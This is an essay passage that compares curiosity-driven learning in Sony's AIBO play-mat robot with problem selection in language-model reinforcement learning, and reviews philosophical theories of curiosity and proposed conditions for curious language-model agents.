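# Whether a training pipeline made of a problem selector and a learner counts as one curious system

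## How a curious robot and a language-model training run choose what to learn

In robotics and machine learning, "curiosity" refers to a family of mechanisms that steer a system towards situations it can learn from. The idea comes from psychology. Robert White argued in 1959 that exploring can be its own reward, even when it brings no food or safety. A year later, Daniel Berlyne placed the most rewarding situations between the familiar and the completely new. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, finds the same idea in several other theories, which hold that interest goes to what lies just beyond present knowledge. Since about 1990, engineers have built this idea into programs that score situations by how much can be learned from them and seek out those with high scores.

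A robot with such a program both picks a situation and learns from it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now often go through a stage of training in which separate components do these two jobs. A *selector* decides which problems come next. It may be a fixed rule, a trained predictor or another language model. The *learner* is the language model that attempts those problems, and the training changes its weights (its adjustable internal numbers). A *pipeline* is the running system made up of the selector, the learner, a checker that marks the answers and an update rule that changes the weights.

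People readily call the robot curious. The pipeline behaves very similarly, choosing problems at the edge of the learner's ability and dropping them once the learner has mastered them. The question is whether the selector, the learner, the whole pipeline or none of these is curious. No published work seems to address the question in quite these terms, so an answer has to draw on the philosophy of curiosity, theories of agency, the debate about extended and group minds, and the engineering.

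"Curious" here refers to an *interest-like functional state*, which directs a system towards what it can learn from and weakens once the system has learned it. Whether a robot or a pipeline feels anything is a separate, open question. The *bearer* of the state is whatever the state correctly belongs to, which could be a component, the whole pipeline or nothing. "Choose" means only that a computation returns one option out of several.

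### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

The most useful robot for the comparison comes from Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) explains each part of the robot's motivation system, called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity.

The first part is a learning machine, M, which predicts the next sensor readings from the current ones and a possible action. After the robot acts, M's error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual readings, and M learns from the new example. A second machine, metaM, learns to predict the size of M's errors. A third module, the knowledge gain assessor, tracks the average error over time and estimates how far it would drop if the robot entered a given situation. Finally, the program lists candidate actions and carries out the one with the largest estimated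 drop.

Several earlier curious robots had no third module. They used metaM's output directly and went wherever the predicted error was largest. This works well when everything in the environment is learnable, but an ordinary room contains things the robot can't learn to predict. For example, a robot that runs fast into a wall bounces off in a direction it could predict only with perfect knowledge of its own body and the wall, so the error stays high and the robot keeps running into the wall. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004), an earlier account of the project, gives the example of a television on an empty channel. Nothing is harder to predict than the "snow" on the screen, so a robot that seeks out error would watch it for hours.

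Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity therefore rewards the *fall* in error. For each kind of situation the program keeps a list of past errors. It averages the most recent ones, averages an earlier stretch of the same length, and takes the difference:

learning progress = earlier mean error − recent mean error

The reward is positive while predictions improve and negative while they get worse. It is zero when the prediction error stays constant, however high or low it is.

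Suppose the robot has three regions of experience. In the first, where it bashes a hanging toy, the mean error has fallen from 0.40 to 0.30. In the second, where it faces the snowy television, the error has stayed at 0.80. In the third, where it faces a blank wall, the error has stayed at 0.02. Learning progress is 0.10 in the first region and zero in the other two, so the robot goes on bashing the toy. A robot that sought high error would pick the television. If the error for the toy then falls to 0.05 with practice and stops there, progress in that region also drops to zero, and the robot turns to whichever region now shows the steepest fall in error.

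The program has to compare errors within the same kind of situation. If it compared its latest errors with the ones immediately before, no matter what the robot had been doing, a turn from the television to the blank wall would register as a fall in error from 0.80 to 0.02. That is apparent progress of 0.78, almost eight times what the toy offers, but the robot would have learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues describe this failure in an earlier generation of progress-seeking systems, where the robot repeatedly opens and shuts its eyes in front of the snow and collects a reward each time it shuts them.

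Their remedy is to compare errors only within similar situations. At the start, one region covers every combination of sensor reading and motor setting. When a region has gathered more than a set number of examples (50 in the 2004 version), the program splits it in two at the point that makes the outcomes within each part most alike. Each region has its own small predictor and its own list of errors, and a new region inherits its parent's list. No engineer tells the robot which activities exist. The robot also acts at random some of the time (a fifth of the time in the 2004 version), so it keeps collecting examples from regions where it currently expects no progress.

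Oudeyer and colleagues first tried the system on a simulated two-wheeled robot that emits sounds near a toy. Sounds in one range of pitch make the toy wander at random. Sounds in a second range make it jump to the robot, so the distance between them is trivial to predict. In the third range the toy stands still, and the distance depends on how the robot drives its wheels, which is harder to learn but still learnable. For about 250 steps the robot used all pitches equally. It then concentrated on the easy range and later on the wheel-dependent one, spending little time on the random range. Over 100 repetitions it mastered the wheel-dependent range about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random.

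### The play-mat experiment

The better-known test used a real robot, Sony's dog-shaped AIBO, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and one it could bash. The robot could turn its head, swing a leg, or crouch and bite, and five numbers set the details of these movements. Its three sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. It started with no information about how its movements affected its sensors. To detect a swinging toy, for instance, it had to strike in the right direction and look the same way, so random movement would nearly always have produced nothing.

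In one run that Oudeyer and colleagues report in detail, the robot began with random actions, then stopped biting and bashing and only moved its head. Next it bit in all directions, mostly at the air, and then it bashed, again without looking at any toy in particular. After a period of looking around one of the objects, it spent two periods biting the bitable toy, often successfully. Finally, it successfully bashed the other toy, though nobody had programmed biting or bashing the toys as a goal.

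Since a single run took many hours, the team tested how regular this order is by fitting a model of the play mat to several thousand recorded actions and running 200 simulated experiments. The full sequence, with "just looking" first and unsuccessful versions of both skills before successful ones, appeared in 34% of them. Every run reached a period of repeated successful biting, and 78% reached one of repeated successful bashing. Some runs reversed the order of the two skills. The robot's focus therefore shifts reliably and tends to move from easier activities to harder ones, but the full sequence is only one of several outcomes. The environment was also simple, since each toy came to rest before the next action. Oudeyer describes a richer version in which a second robot imitates the learner's sounds, and the typical sequence there ends with the learner vocalising towards the second robot.

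### One round of training with a selector

The language-model training run starts with a set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results. The model is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and changes to earn more reward. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the simplest versions that includes a problem selector.

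A round starts with a random draw of candidate questions, usually four times as many as the learner will train on. The learner writes eight attempts at each. The checker marks an attempt 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For each question, the selector computes the *pass rate* p, the share of attempts that are correct, and a *learnability score*, p(1 − p). It keeps the highest-scoring questions. The update rule then changes the learner's weights so that the correct attempts on those questions become more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The next round begins with a fresh draw and the slightly altered learner.

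The score is the variance of a result that can only be 0 or 1, so it is largest when the learner succeeds half the time. Group-relative training, a common family of update rules, uses the reward of each attempt minus the average reward of its group, which is shown in the last two columns below.

| Correct out of 8 | Pass rate p | Score p(1 − p) | Each correct attempt | Each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
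| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.109 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.109 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the group's average, so every difference from that average is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

Such wasted groups are common when the learner's success rate is far from one half. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) gives the chance of one as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the learner's chance of solving the question and G is the number of attempts in the group. With eight attempts, that chance is under 1% for a question the learner solves half the time and about 34% for one it solves an eighth of the time.

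There is also a theoretical case for the score. Foster and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the expected improvement from one update has an upper bound, which for several standard algorithms is proportional to p(1 − p). Their bound does not depend on the score for GRPO, a popular algorithm that also divides each difference by the group's standard deviation. Mahrooghi and colleagues derive a different bound for GRPO that still contains the square root of p(1 − p). Because these results are only upper bounds, a high score allows a large improvement but does not guarantee one.

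With PPO, an older algorithm, the selector raised final test accuracy on competition mathematics problems from 19.1% to 21.8% and reached the previous best accuracy in two and a half times fewer steps. Its choices also went through something like the robot's stages. On the competition problems, it first selected questions with short model solutions and later selected ones with longer solutions, although it never saw the solutions. On an easier set of school problems, where the learner came close to 95% accuracy in training, the selector began to run out of high-scoring questions, and Foster and colleagues had to double the pool of candidates.

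Large training runs use cruder selectors of the same type. Before each stage of training, *LiteResearcher* (2026) made eight attempts at each question and kept only questions with one to seven correct attempts. *Olmo 3* (2025) filters after the attempts, discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling more to keep the batch at full size. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) removed problems that the model already solved every time and used a preset schedule that moved steadily from high pass rates to low ones. It measured the pass rates again only when progress levelled off, so between measurements the selection did not account for what the learner had just learned. By contrast, Mahrooghi and colleagues train a second, small language model to predict, before the learner makes any attempts, which questions it will sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong.

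### Where the two cases differ

The robot, like the pipeline, is made of parts. M predicts what will happen but never picks an action. A separate module, which assesses knowledge gain, picks actions based on M's record without making any predictions about toys. Oudeyer and colleagues say that in an efficient implementation these machines are "not easily separable", and that they kept them apart mainly for ease of explanation. For example, a region's list of errors is both a predictor's record and the basis for the next choice. But they also say that M, metaM or the assessor could be replaced with a different implementation, much as Foster and colleagues could add their selector to existing training software in fewer than 20 lines of code. Anyone who denies that the pipeline is curious because its modules are replaceable must also deny that the robot is curious.

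The position of the reward is a better basis for comparing the two systems. Reinforcement learning distinguishes the part that acts from the *critic*, the part that evaluates behaviour and issues reward. Traditional models put the critic outside the agent. Oudeyer and colleagues put it inside the robot, as Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had argued one may, and it rewards learning progress. The robot's actions therefore depend directly on how much it is learning. In the pipeline, the learnability score determines which problems are selected, but the update rule rewards the learner only for correct answers, not for working on a problem it could learn from.

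The learner does not choose its problems either, though descriptions of these methods can make this unclear. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which the model "uses its own performance to decide" where training should focus. In the paper's algorithm for learning from worked examples, the checker marks the learner's current answers, and the marks determine which problems the next round concentrates on. The learner contributes only its performance, as a pupil does when a teacher uses the pupil's marks to choose the next worksheet, and we would not normally say that the pupil chose the worksheet.

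This point has limits, though, because M does not choose either. People who call the robot curious mean the whole machine, including M, and M alone would be a poor candidate. The pipeline's learner corresponds more closely to M than to the robot, although it does more than M because it produces the attempts as well as learning from them. Comparing the learner with the robot therefore compares a part with a whole. The whole robot is easy to identify because a single body carries out the chosen action and collects the resulting data. It is much less obvious what, if anything, could unify a pipeline in this way.

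The two systems also depend on people in different ways. The robot needs no answer key, because it can measure its error by comparing its prediction with its next sensor reading, and it divides its experience into activities by itself. The pipeline in its basic form needs people to prepare a stock of problems and a checker. Self-play systems, in which a component writes new problems for the learner, reduce the need for prepared problems.

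The last difference is that the robot's learning progress compares performance at two times, while the training run's learnability score describes it at one. Foster and colleagues illustrate this with a question that nobody can learn to answer, "I just flipped a coin. Is it head or tails?" A learner that guesses will be right about half the time, so the question's score will stay near 0.25, the highest possible. For the robot, the same steady error means zero progress and no reason to return. The selector in effect has a milder form of the old problem with television snow, because it does pass over problems on which the learner always fails.

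The score also doesn't distinguish improvement from decline. If a learner that used to solve a problem seven times in eight now solves it four times in eight, the score rises from 0.109 to 0.25, whereas the robot's reward would be negative. Some later systems use the absolute size of the change, so that a loss of skill leads to as much practice as a gain does; *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) gives a formula of this type. Foster's selector keeps no record from one round to the next, so it cannot measure progress. Researchers who compare selection methods treat the two quantities as alternatives. For example, *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) includes absolute learning progress and intermediate difficulty as separate baselines.

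Problems with similar pass rates can differ widely in how much a model learns from them. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solvability*, trained a small language model on 2,048 mathematics problems for 20 passes and tracked each problem separately. Among problems that started with similar pass rates, some rose steadily, some stayed flat and some declined. Two independent runs on overlapping sets mostly assigned the shared problems to the same type of curve, which suggests that the pattern was largely a property of the problem under that training method. Training only on the 41% of problems that responded well matched the final accuracy of the full set in 3.6 times fewer steps. Foster and colleagues had found that, even after a model had been through heavy reinforcement learning, many questions still scored highly for it, but training on them barely improved it.

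Zhou and colleagues use "learnability" for a problem's response to training and "solvability" for its pass rate, so in their terms Foster's learnability score measures solvability. They also built a selector that uses measured improvement. A short trial run gives each problem an early and a late pass rate, and the problem's weight is the gain, if any, multiplied by the room for improvement at the start. This is much closer to the robot's reward, but the weights are fixed before the main training begins, so a problem on which the learner improved in the trial keeps its weight after the learner has mastered it. Foster's score fades as the learner masters a problem, but it does not distinguish a problem that is teaching the learner something from one that never will. An interest-like state, as defined above, has to both fade with mastery and make that distinction. Zhou and colleagues also multiply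 their fixed weights by a score that tracks the learner during training, and of the selectors described here, that combination is the closest to the robot's.

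## What a system must do to count as curious or interested

Under the working definition, an interest-like state draws a system to what it can learn from and fades as the system learns. This leaves open whether a curious system must also represent its own ignorance, want knowledge for its own sake, or find learning rewarding. Philosophers disagree about all three requirements, mostly with animals in mind. In 2026, a group of machine-learning researchers proposed conditions for agents built on language models.

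### Episodes, tendencies and interest

"Curious" can describe an episode or a standing tendency. Peter Carruthers explains the difference in *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* by comparing curiosity with fear. Someone who is afraid of dogs feels fear when they see one loose in the park, but they are also afraid of dogs while asleep, which presumably means that meeting a dog would frighten them. Likewise, a football fan may feel curious about a result when something reminds them that the match is over, and in another sense may have been curious about it all day. Philosophers call the episode *occurrent* curiosity and the tendency *dispositional* curiosity. Dispositional curiosity is a tendency to have the episodes, so a switched-off robot counts as curious only if it would have them when running. The theories below are about the episodes.

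Carruthers suggests that curiosity and interest differ mainly in what the situation requires. We call people interested when they only need to keep paying attention, and curious when they must act to find out, such as by walking over, asking someone or searching their memory. By this test the robot on the play mat is more curious than interested, because it learns almost nothing unless it moves. The line isn't sharp, since for Schmitt and Lahroodi curiosity itself begins when something draws our attention and then holds it. Carruthers thinks the underlying mechanisms are probably similar, so most of what follows should hold for interest too, with continued attention in place of other investigative actions.

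### Curiosity as a functional state

If curiosity is a functional state, it is defined by what causes it, what it does and what ends it, whatever it is made of. Hunger, the usual example, is caused by lack of food, makes an animal look for food and eat, and ends with nourishment. A rat and an octopus can both be hungry even though their nervous systems are very different.

Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, gives a similar profile for curiosity. A perceived lack, such as the lack of an answer, triggers it. It motivates inquiry, varies in intensity, and can be frustrated or satisfied, and satisfying it is rewarding. People feel this intensity, but experimenters can also measure an aspect of it. Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, describes rhesus monkeys that gave up some of their juice to learn the outcomes of gambles, although the information was useless to them. They gave up more when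 the odds were closer to fifty-fifty, where the learnability score p(1 − p) also peaks.

"Function" can also mean what a state is for. Curiosity is for gaining knowledge, much as hunger is for taking in nutrients. But Carruthers points out that a hungry animal need not have nutrients in mind as its goal, since it may simply want to eat the food in front of it. A curious animal need not have knowledge in mind either. Much of the philosophical dispute is about what a curious creature mentally represents rather than what curiosity achieves.

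Calling a system curious also explains little by itself. Murayama and Jach argue in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher order behavior* that motivation is a pattern people construe from regularities in behaviour and experience, rather than a single inner cause of behaviour, and they look to the underlying computations for the explanation. If they are right, someone who says "the rat explores because it is curious" must still explain what registers the gap in the rat's knowledge and how that changes where the rat goes.

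The rat is a good test case. When researchers put infant rats in an unfamiliar maze, the pups run up and down the corridors and sniff in the corners while their hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, builds a map of the place. Hunger doesn't explain this behaviour. Nagel collects older experiments in which rats explored mazes just after a meal, crossed an electrified floor to reach new areas, and, after 24 hours without food, ignored available food until they had investigated their fresh bedding.

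The exploration is also not random. A rat that has just explored the left branch of a fork will usually take the right one when put back at the junction. This preference largely disappears in mazes where both branches quickly lead to the same spot, so the rat seems to be seeking the less familiar place rather than a change of direction. A theory of curiosity therefore has to explain why the pup explores without being fed for it, why it favours places it knows less well, and why it gradually stops.

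### Curiosity as a desire to know

On the traditional account, curiosity is a desire to know. Haziza defends this account by arguing separately that curiosity is a desire and that only knowledge satisfies it. For the first claim, Haziza can find no state other than desire that shares all of curiosity's profile, described above. For the second, it sounds incoherent to say "I know who won the game, but I'm curious who won the game." Belief without knowledge can leave a person curious. Someone with a lottery ticket may believe, correctly and with good reason, that it lost, and still be curious about the result.

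Haziza counts a desire to know as curiosity only if it is *intrinsic*, meaning that the person wants the knowledge at least partly for its own sake. Someone who urgently needs medicine wants to know whether the pharmacy is open, and someone whose boss has sent them to count the stairs in a building wants to know how many there are, but neither has to be curious. The desire must also be to *come* to know, because people can want to keep knowledge they already have without being curious about it.

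In a third case, from Jane Friedman, a box contains something that will kill anyone who knows what it is. You might be very curious about the contents and yet say that you don't want to know. Haziza replies that you do want to know, but your desire to stay alive outweighs that desire, much as a dieter may want chocolate and decide against it. Curiosity is thus a *some-things-considered* desire, one that other desires may outweigh.

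The theory also covers phrases such as "curious to see". For Haziza, being curious to do something is wanting to do it in order to know something. Suppose Ann is curious to see Bob's new painting. After seeing it, she may want to see it again for pleasure, but she is no longer curious to see it unless there is more to find out. On this reading, a pup that is curious to enter the left-hand corridor wants to go in to find out what is there.

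The main objection to treating curiosity as a desire to know is that many curious animals seem unable to think about their own minds. A desire to know is *metacognitive*, because it is a desire about one's own mind. In *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024), Carruthers argues that, on this view, we must either deny that cats and rats are really curious or credit them with a capacity for self-awareness for which we lack evidence.

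Haziza answers that the usual reasons for calling animals curious are equally good reasons for saying that they want to know things. We say that a cat wants to look out of the window, which is a desire about the cat's own state. If sniffing around a strange object is evidence of curiosity because curious humans do the same, it is evidence of a desire to know for the same reason. The objector needs a separate reason to think that being curious demands less of an animal than wanting to know does.

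Haziza also denies that a desire to know requires a concept of knowledge. Both sides accept that a curious animal can somehow detect what it doesn't know, since otherwise it couldn't start investigating when it lacks knowledge and stop when it has it. Haziza sees no reason to deny that an agent can have mental states about a condition if it reliably detects whether the condition holds and reliably brings it about when it doesn't. The pup detects which parts of the maze it hasn't mapped and acts to map them, which is enough for it to want to know the layout.

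This reply lets the rat count as curious, but it also means that having a desire to know requires very little. A thermostat also detects when a room is too cold and brings it up to temperature. Haziza's condition applies to agents, which presumably excludes thermostats. A rat is clearly an agent, but the condition doesn't specify what else is.

Nagel's defence of the same account adds a mechanism, which she explains by comparing curiosity with thirst. Neurons in the forebrain measure ion concentration, and this measurement drives drinking, but thirst exists to keep the whole body's fluids in balance, not to produce a particular reading in the forebrain. In curiosity, surprise takes the place of the ion measurement. Animals learn when events violate their expectations, so an animal that finds surprise rewarding will tend to gain knowledge, even if it has no concept of knowledge. The pup goes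 where it can't predict what it will meet, and the maze loses its appeal as it stops being surprising.

An agent that seeks surprise can get stuck, like the robot with the television. Nagel concedes that such artificial agents may spend their time watching coin flips or a screen whose channel changes at random. She suggests that animals avoid this partly because they have few ways of producing random events, and partly because some surprises lead to further ones. In one experiment, people left alone for four minutes with trick pens clicked an average of 4.16 pens that might or might not give a shock, compared with 1.69 they knew to be safe and 1.03 they knew would shock them. A person who clicks a pen learns something lasting about it, unlike someone who watches a coin flip.

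Nagel also separates learning from curiosity. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and nothing for finding anything out. She calls it completely incurious, though it learned a great deal about chess. It didn't need curiosity because chess gives frequent and complete feedback. Rewards are much rarer in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a random player would reach the first one about once in 500,000 attempts. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, scored no points in that game after a million rounds of training, while an average human scores about 4,700 and programs with artificial curiosity do well. A system can therefore learn very well without being curious, and whether it needs curiosity depends on how rarely its environment provides rewards.

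### Curiosity as a state with a question for its content

Whitcomb (2010), in *Curiosity was framed*, agrees that curiosity is a desire that only knowledge satisfies, but denies that a curious creature must have a concept of knowledge. A defender of the traditional view might reply that animals may think of knowledge under some simpler concept, just as Aristotle could thirst for H₂O without the concept of H₂O because he thought of it as water. Whitcomb finds it more plausible that small children and animals can be curious with no concept of the state that would satisfy them. They must still be able to think about whatever they are curious about.

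Whitcomb concludes that the content of curiosity is a question. We express beliefs by asserting and curiosity by asking, so if beliefs have statements as their contents, it is natural for curiosity to have questions. The content of the pup's state would be something like *what is around here*, which concerns the maze and not the pup's mind. Related theories by Friedman (2013) and Carruthers (2018) also give curiosity a question as its content, but treat it as its own kind of attitude rather than an ordinary desire.

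In Whitcomb's theory, knowledge satisfies curiosity as nourishment satisfies hunger. A pill that makes a hungry person feel nourished doesn't satisfy their hunger, and likewise someone who only seems to have found the truth hasn't satisfied their curiosity. The robot that opened and shut its eyes in front of television snow was like the person who took the pill, because it received the reward for learning without learning anything.

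Haziza objects that nobody desires a question. Suppose Ann wants both to know and to see what Bob is doing. These are different desires, because she could satisfy the first by telephone. If the content of both were just the question *what is Bob doing?*, they would be the same desire. Friedman and Carruthers avoid this problem by not classing curiosity as a desire, but this makes it harder to explain why "I'm curious why dogs bark, but I have no desire to know" sounds like a contradiction.

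The question theory may also bring metacognition back in. Fear starts when an animal assesses something as dangerous, so curiosity would seem to start when an animal assesses itself as ignorant. Carruthers's first answer was that ignorance can cause curiosity without the animal representing its own ignorance. His example is a female chimpanzee who hears the dominant male threaten an adolescent. Activity builds up in her brain for each possible outcome, and "the dominant male will win" quickly reaches the threshold for a prediction, so she pays no further attention. If the second-ranking male threatens the dominant one instead, the two predictions inhibit each other and neither reaches the threshold, so she looks up to see who will win.

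Carruthers now prefers a version in which a separate group of neurons signals ignorance and competes with the groups that represent particular outcomes. Without this signal, curiosity could start only after the other groups had failed to settle on an outcome for a set time, but it often starts almost immediately. The signal represents ignorance, but it plays only this one role and does not require the animal to represent its own mind. Proust (2019) reaches a similar position from the other side of the debate. She argues that animals can monitor whether they are reaching an informational goal without representing their mental states as mental states, and she calls this metacognition.

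The maze raises a different difficulty, which Carruthers now counts against his earlier theory. If the pup's question is *what is around here*, the first corridor answers it, but the pup keeps exploring and tapers off as the place becomes familiar. One reply is that people usually have a more specific question in mind than their words express. A visitor looking for lunch who asks "What is near here?" doesn't want to hear about a church, and a list of two restaurants may be only part of the answer. The pup's question could be about landmarks good enough to navigate by, which also allows partial answers. Carruthers accepts that this would work but doubts that a rat, let alone a bee, has such complex thoughts. Something in the pup must track how much of the maze remains unfamiliar, and a measure that falls gradually would do this more simply than an elaborate question.

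Human curiosity may not require questions either. *Two kinds of curiosity* (2024) describes a form of curiosity directed at an object that matters to the inquirer emotionally as well as intellectually, and compares this curiosity to love. Whitcomb handles such cases by saying that being curious about an object means having questions about it.

### Curiosity as an urge to investigate

In *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, Carruthers removes the question and keeps the signal of ignorance. Suppose the pup comes to an unfamiliar turning. It fails to recognise the place, and the signal of ignorance becomes active. The signal directly triggers tendencies to attend, approach and sniff, before the pup makes any decision. The pup's brain predicts what those movements would look and feel like, as brains routinely do to guide movement. It then assigns the predicted actions a value based on innate preferences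 and past rewards, which makes going round the corner seem attractive.

That value lets the pup weigh exploring against eating or hiding. If it goes round the corner, what it learns there is rewarding, which strengthens its tendency to investigate in similar situations. As the maze becomes familiar, the signal of ignorance weakens, and the urge to investigate and the expected reward weaken with it. All of these quantities can vary by degrees, so the gradual fading needs no special explanation.

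Carruthers's main argument is that this theory explains the same behaviour with fewer assumptions, since it needs no concept of knowledge and no concepts such as *what* and *where*. Other research supports most of its components. In one experiment, people moved a figure on a screen according to whether a word was a noun or an adjective. They were faster to move it towards pleasant words and away from unpleasant ones, although the words' meaning was irrelevant to the task. Something that seems good apparently produces an automatic urge to get closer, which can control whatever movement achieves that.

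The motoric theory also explains how curiosity competes with other motives. A person watching a bear may be both curious about what it will do and afraid. On this theory, curiosity attracts the person to the act of watching, which can be compared directly with running away. If the content of curiosity were only the question *what will the bear do?*, it would be unclear how the person could weigh it against how bad it would be for the bear to approach. Poli, O'Reilly and colleagues (2024) argue that animals have to balance curiosity against drives such as hunger and safety.

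A defender of the question theory could say that the pup still implicitly asks a question through its behaviour. Carruthers allows this way of talking but regards it as a gloss, because the signal, the urge and the reward already account for everything the pup does.

Nagel raises a harder objection to the version of Carruthers's theory that still contained questions, in which curiosity was a reaction to something the animal failed to recognise. Curious animals also explore unprompted, as when a hungry rat digs through its bedding with food in full view. People can also grow more curious about a sealed envelope that has looked the same for three days. The motoric theory has the same problem because it keeps the signal of ignorance. Carruthers responds that the brain also evaluates ideas that come up while the mind wanders, and that such an idea can set off the signal without any new stimulus.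 He admits that spontaneous curiosity is harder to explain than the provoked kind. His answer fits the envelope reasonably well, since a person can think about the contents without looking at it, but it is less clear what the rat could be thinking of in the bedding.

Carruthers uses ordinary reward learning to explain how curiosity could extend from sniffing in corners to wondering about the origin of the universe. For example, an adult reading a story to a child asks "What will little bear do?", the page turns, and the answer satisfies the child's own curiosity. The child thus learns that asking questions, like other investigative actions, can be rewarding. In the same way, topics that a person has enjoyed learning about come to seem promising, which would explain why people are curious about such different things.

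The three theories predict nearly the same behaviour for the pup and differ mainly over what is in its mind. Only the strictest version of the desire-to-know theory, which requires an explicit concept of knowledge, would deny that the pup is curious, and Haziza and Nagel both reject that version. In all three theories, something sensitive to ignorance starts the exploration and learning ends it. These two conditions are enough for a functional account, and engineers can look for them in a machine without settling whether it has concepts.

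### Five conditions for agents built on language models

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar core idea into explicit conditions. It criticizes the loose use of "curiosity" for language-model agents, which are language models that take actions such as running commands or searching the web. A model in use is a fixed function that maps its input text to probabilities for what comes next. Letting it produce more varied answers changes how those probabilities are used but doesn't improve the model's understanding of its environment.

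They require four things of any curious agent, and a fifth if its curiosity is open-ended. They also suggest behavioural tests for the first four.

| Condition | What it requires | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | The agent predicts how the environment will respond to its actions | The agent predicts an outcome before acting, and testers compare it with what happens |
| Update from interaction | The predictions improve during an episode because of what the agent observes in it | After a controlled set of observations, error on new cases falls more than for an agent that did not receive them |
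| Act in order to learn | The agent selects actions by where it expects its predictions to improve | Between actions of similar value for the task, the agent prefers the more informative one, and stops doing so when testers disable the internal signal |
| Retain the improvement | The improvement outlasts the text that the model can take in at one time | Accuracy survives a reset that keeps the agent's stored state, but not one that also erases it |
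| Choose what to investigate | The agent decides for itself what to try to predict | None proposed |

Suppose two agents are investigating a new material. One produces many varied hypotheses, tests them in no particular order and records each failure. The other keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for every possible experiment, and runs the experiment that will best tell them apart. It then revises the hypotheses and uses them to choose the next experiment. Only the second agent is curious by these conditions, although both try things, observe results and use memory.

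Each condition excludes something that researchers have called curiosity or exploration. Some training methods reward a model for producing text that it finds improbable. These methods fail the first condition because the reward depends on the model's own output, not on how the world responds. Improvement that comes only from earlier training or from looking things up in a fixed collection fails the second. The agent Voyager builds and keeps a library of skills as it acts, but it fails the third condition because it never chooses an action for what that action would teach it.

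A model that reads the results of its own actions can also predict better as its context grows. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that this improvement may meet the first two conditions. On its own it meets neither of the next two, because the model doesn't direct its actions to where it expects to improve, and the improvement is lost once the text leaves the context. They are stricter about ordinary reinforcement learning because they think its weight updates come too late to guide the choice of the next action.

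The first four conditions are demanding but can be met. Sony's curious robot seems to meet them, and Amayuelas and colleagues give WorldLLM as an example built on a language model. Without changing its weights, WorldLLM keeps a set of plain-English hypotheses about how its environment behaves, revises them as results come in, and chooses actions using signals derived from them. Prediction error worked best as a signal, and learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. The third condition allows either signal, so a robot that seeks out high error can also count as curious, even if it ends up watching a television because it can't predict the picture.

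Evidence from animals and people favors signals of expected learning. Liquin and Lombrozo (2024), in *Breaking down (and moving beyond) novelty as a trigger of curiosity*, argue that triggers that indicate a potential for useful learning have stronger empirical support than novelty. Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity and Metacognition*, review experiments in which people choose freely among tasks. In one of these experiments, the models that best fitted people's choices included learning progress. People are also more curious about trivia questions when they are moderately confident of the answer than when they have no clue or feel certain.

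The fifth condition applies only when nobody has supplied a subject to investigate. An agent that designs its own experiments in a field humans have chosen is still curious, but Amayuelas and colleagues call this form task-driven. Open-ended curiosity would require the agent to come up with the problem itself, for example by proposing its own benchmark or field of study. Amayuelas and colleagues know of no system that meets all five conditions.

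The tests matter most when a system's design does not show whether it is curious. Amayuelas and colleagues say that if the relevant computation might be hidden inside a neural network, failing to find it shows only that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", not that the system lacks it. Passing a test shows that a system behaves as required, but not which part is responsible.

Rats come close to passing some of the tests. A rat at a fork with no food down either branch prefers the less familiar one, which roughly meets the first half of the test for acting in order to learn. For the second half, experimenters would have to disable the signal behind the preference. Nagel describes an experiment that bears on retention, in which a noisy remote-controlled car chased rats around an arena with a hidden escape route. Only rats that had grown up with objects to explore found their way out within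 three minutes, so their earlier exploration had apparently left them with something they could use much later.

### The roles that a bearer has to fill

The philosophical theories and the engineering conditions emphasize different things. Whitcomb, for example, says little about reward, and Amayuelas and colleagues have no separate condition for losing interest, although an agent that follows expected improvement will move on when no more is expected. Together, they give five roles. These roles must also be connected. The system must learn about what it was ignorant of, and its interest must fall because of that learning.

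- Registering ignorance or expected gain. Something has to carry information about what the system doesn't yet know or how much it could learn. An animal that wandered at random might cover a whole maze without any such information.
- Selecting because of it. This information has to affect what the system does or attends to next. A model that merely predicts better as it reads more text does not meet this requirement.
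- Learning. The investigation has to leave a lasting change, such as the pup's map of the maze. Someone who keeps flipping a coin to see how it lands gets a new result each time but soon has nothing left to learn.
- Being rewarded by learning. Learning itself has to make investigation attractive or strengthen the tendency to investigate. The employee who counts stairs only because the boss asked is working for a different reward, and so was AlphaZero.
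- Losing interest afterwards. The attraction has to weaken because the system has learned, and not just because it is tired or something has interrupted it. Whitcomb admits to checking an alarm clock five or more times before going to sleep, long after knowing that it is set, and compares this to eating on after being nourished.

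## Where the boundary of a learning agent lies

A system can fill all five roles even if no single part does. So to find out what is curious, we need to know where a system ends and its surroundings begin. Reinforcement learning has a standard diagram of that boundary, which researchers redrew when they began to build curious programs.

### The agent and the organism

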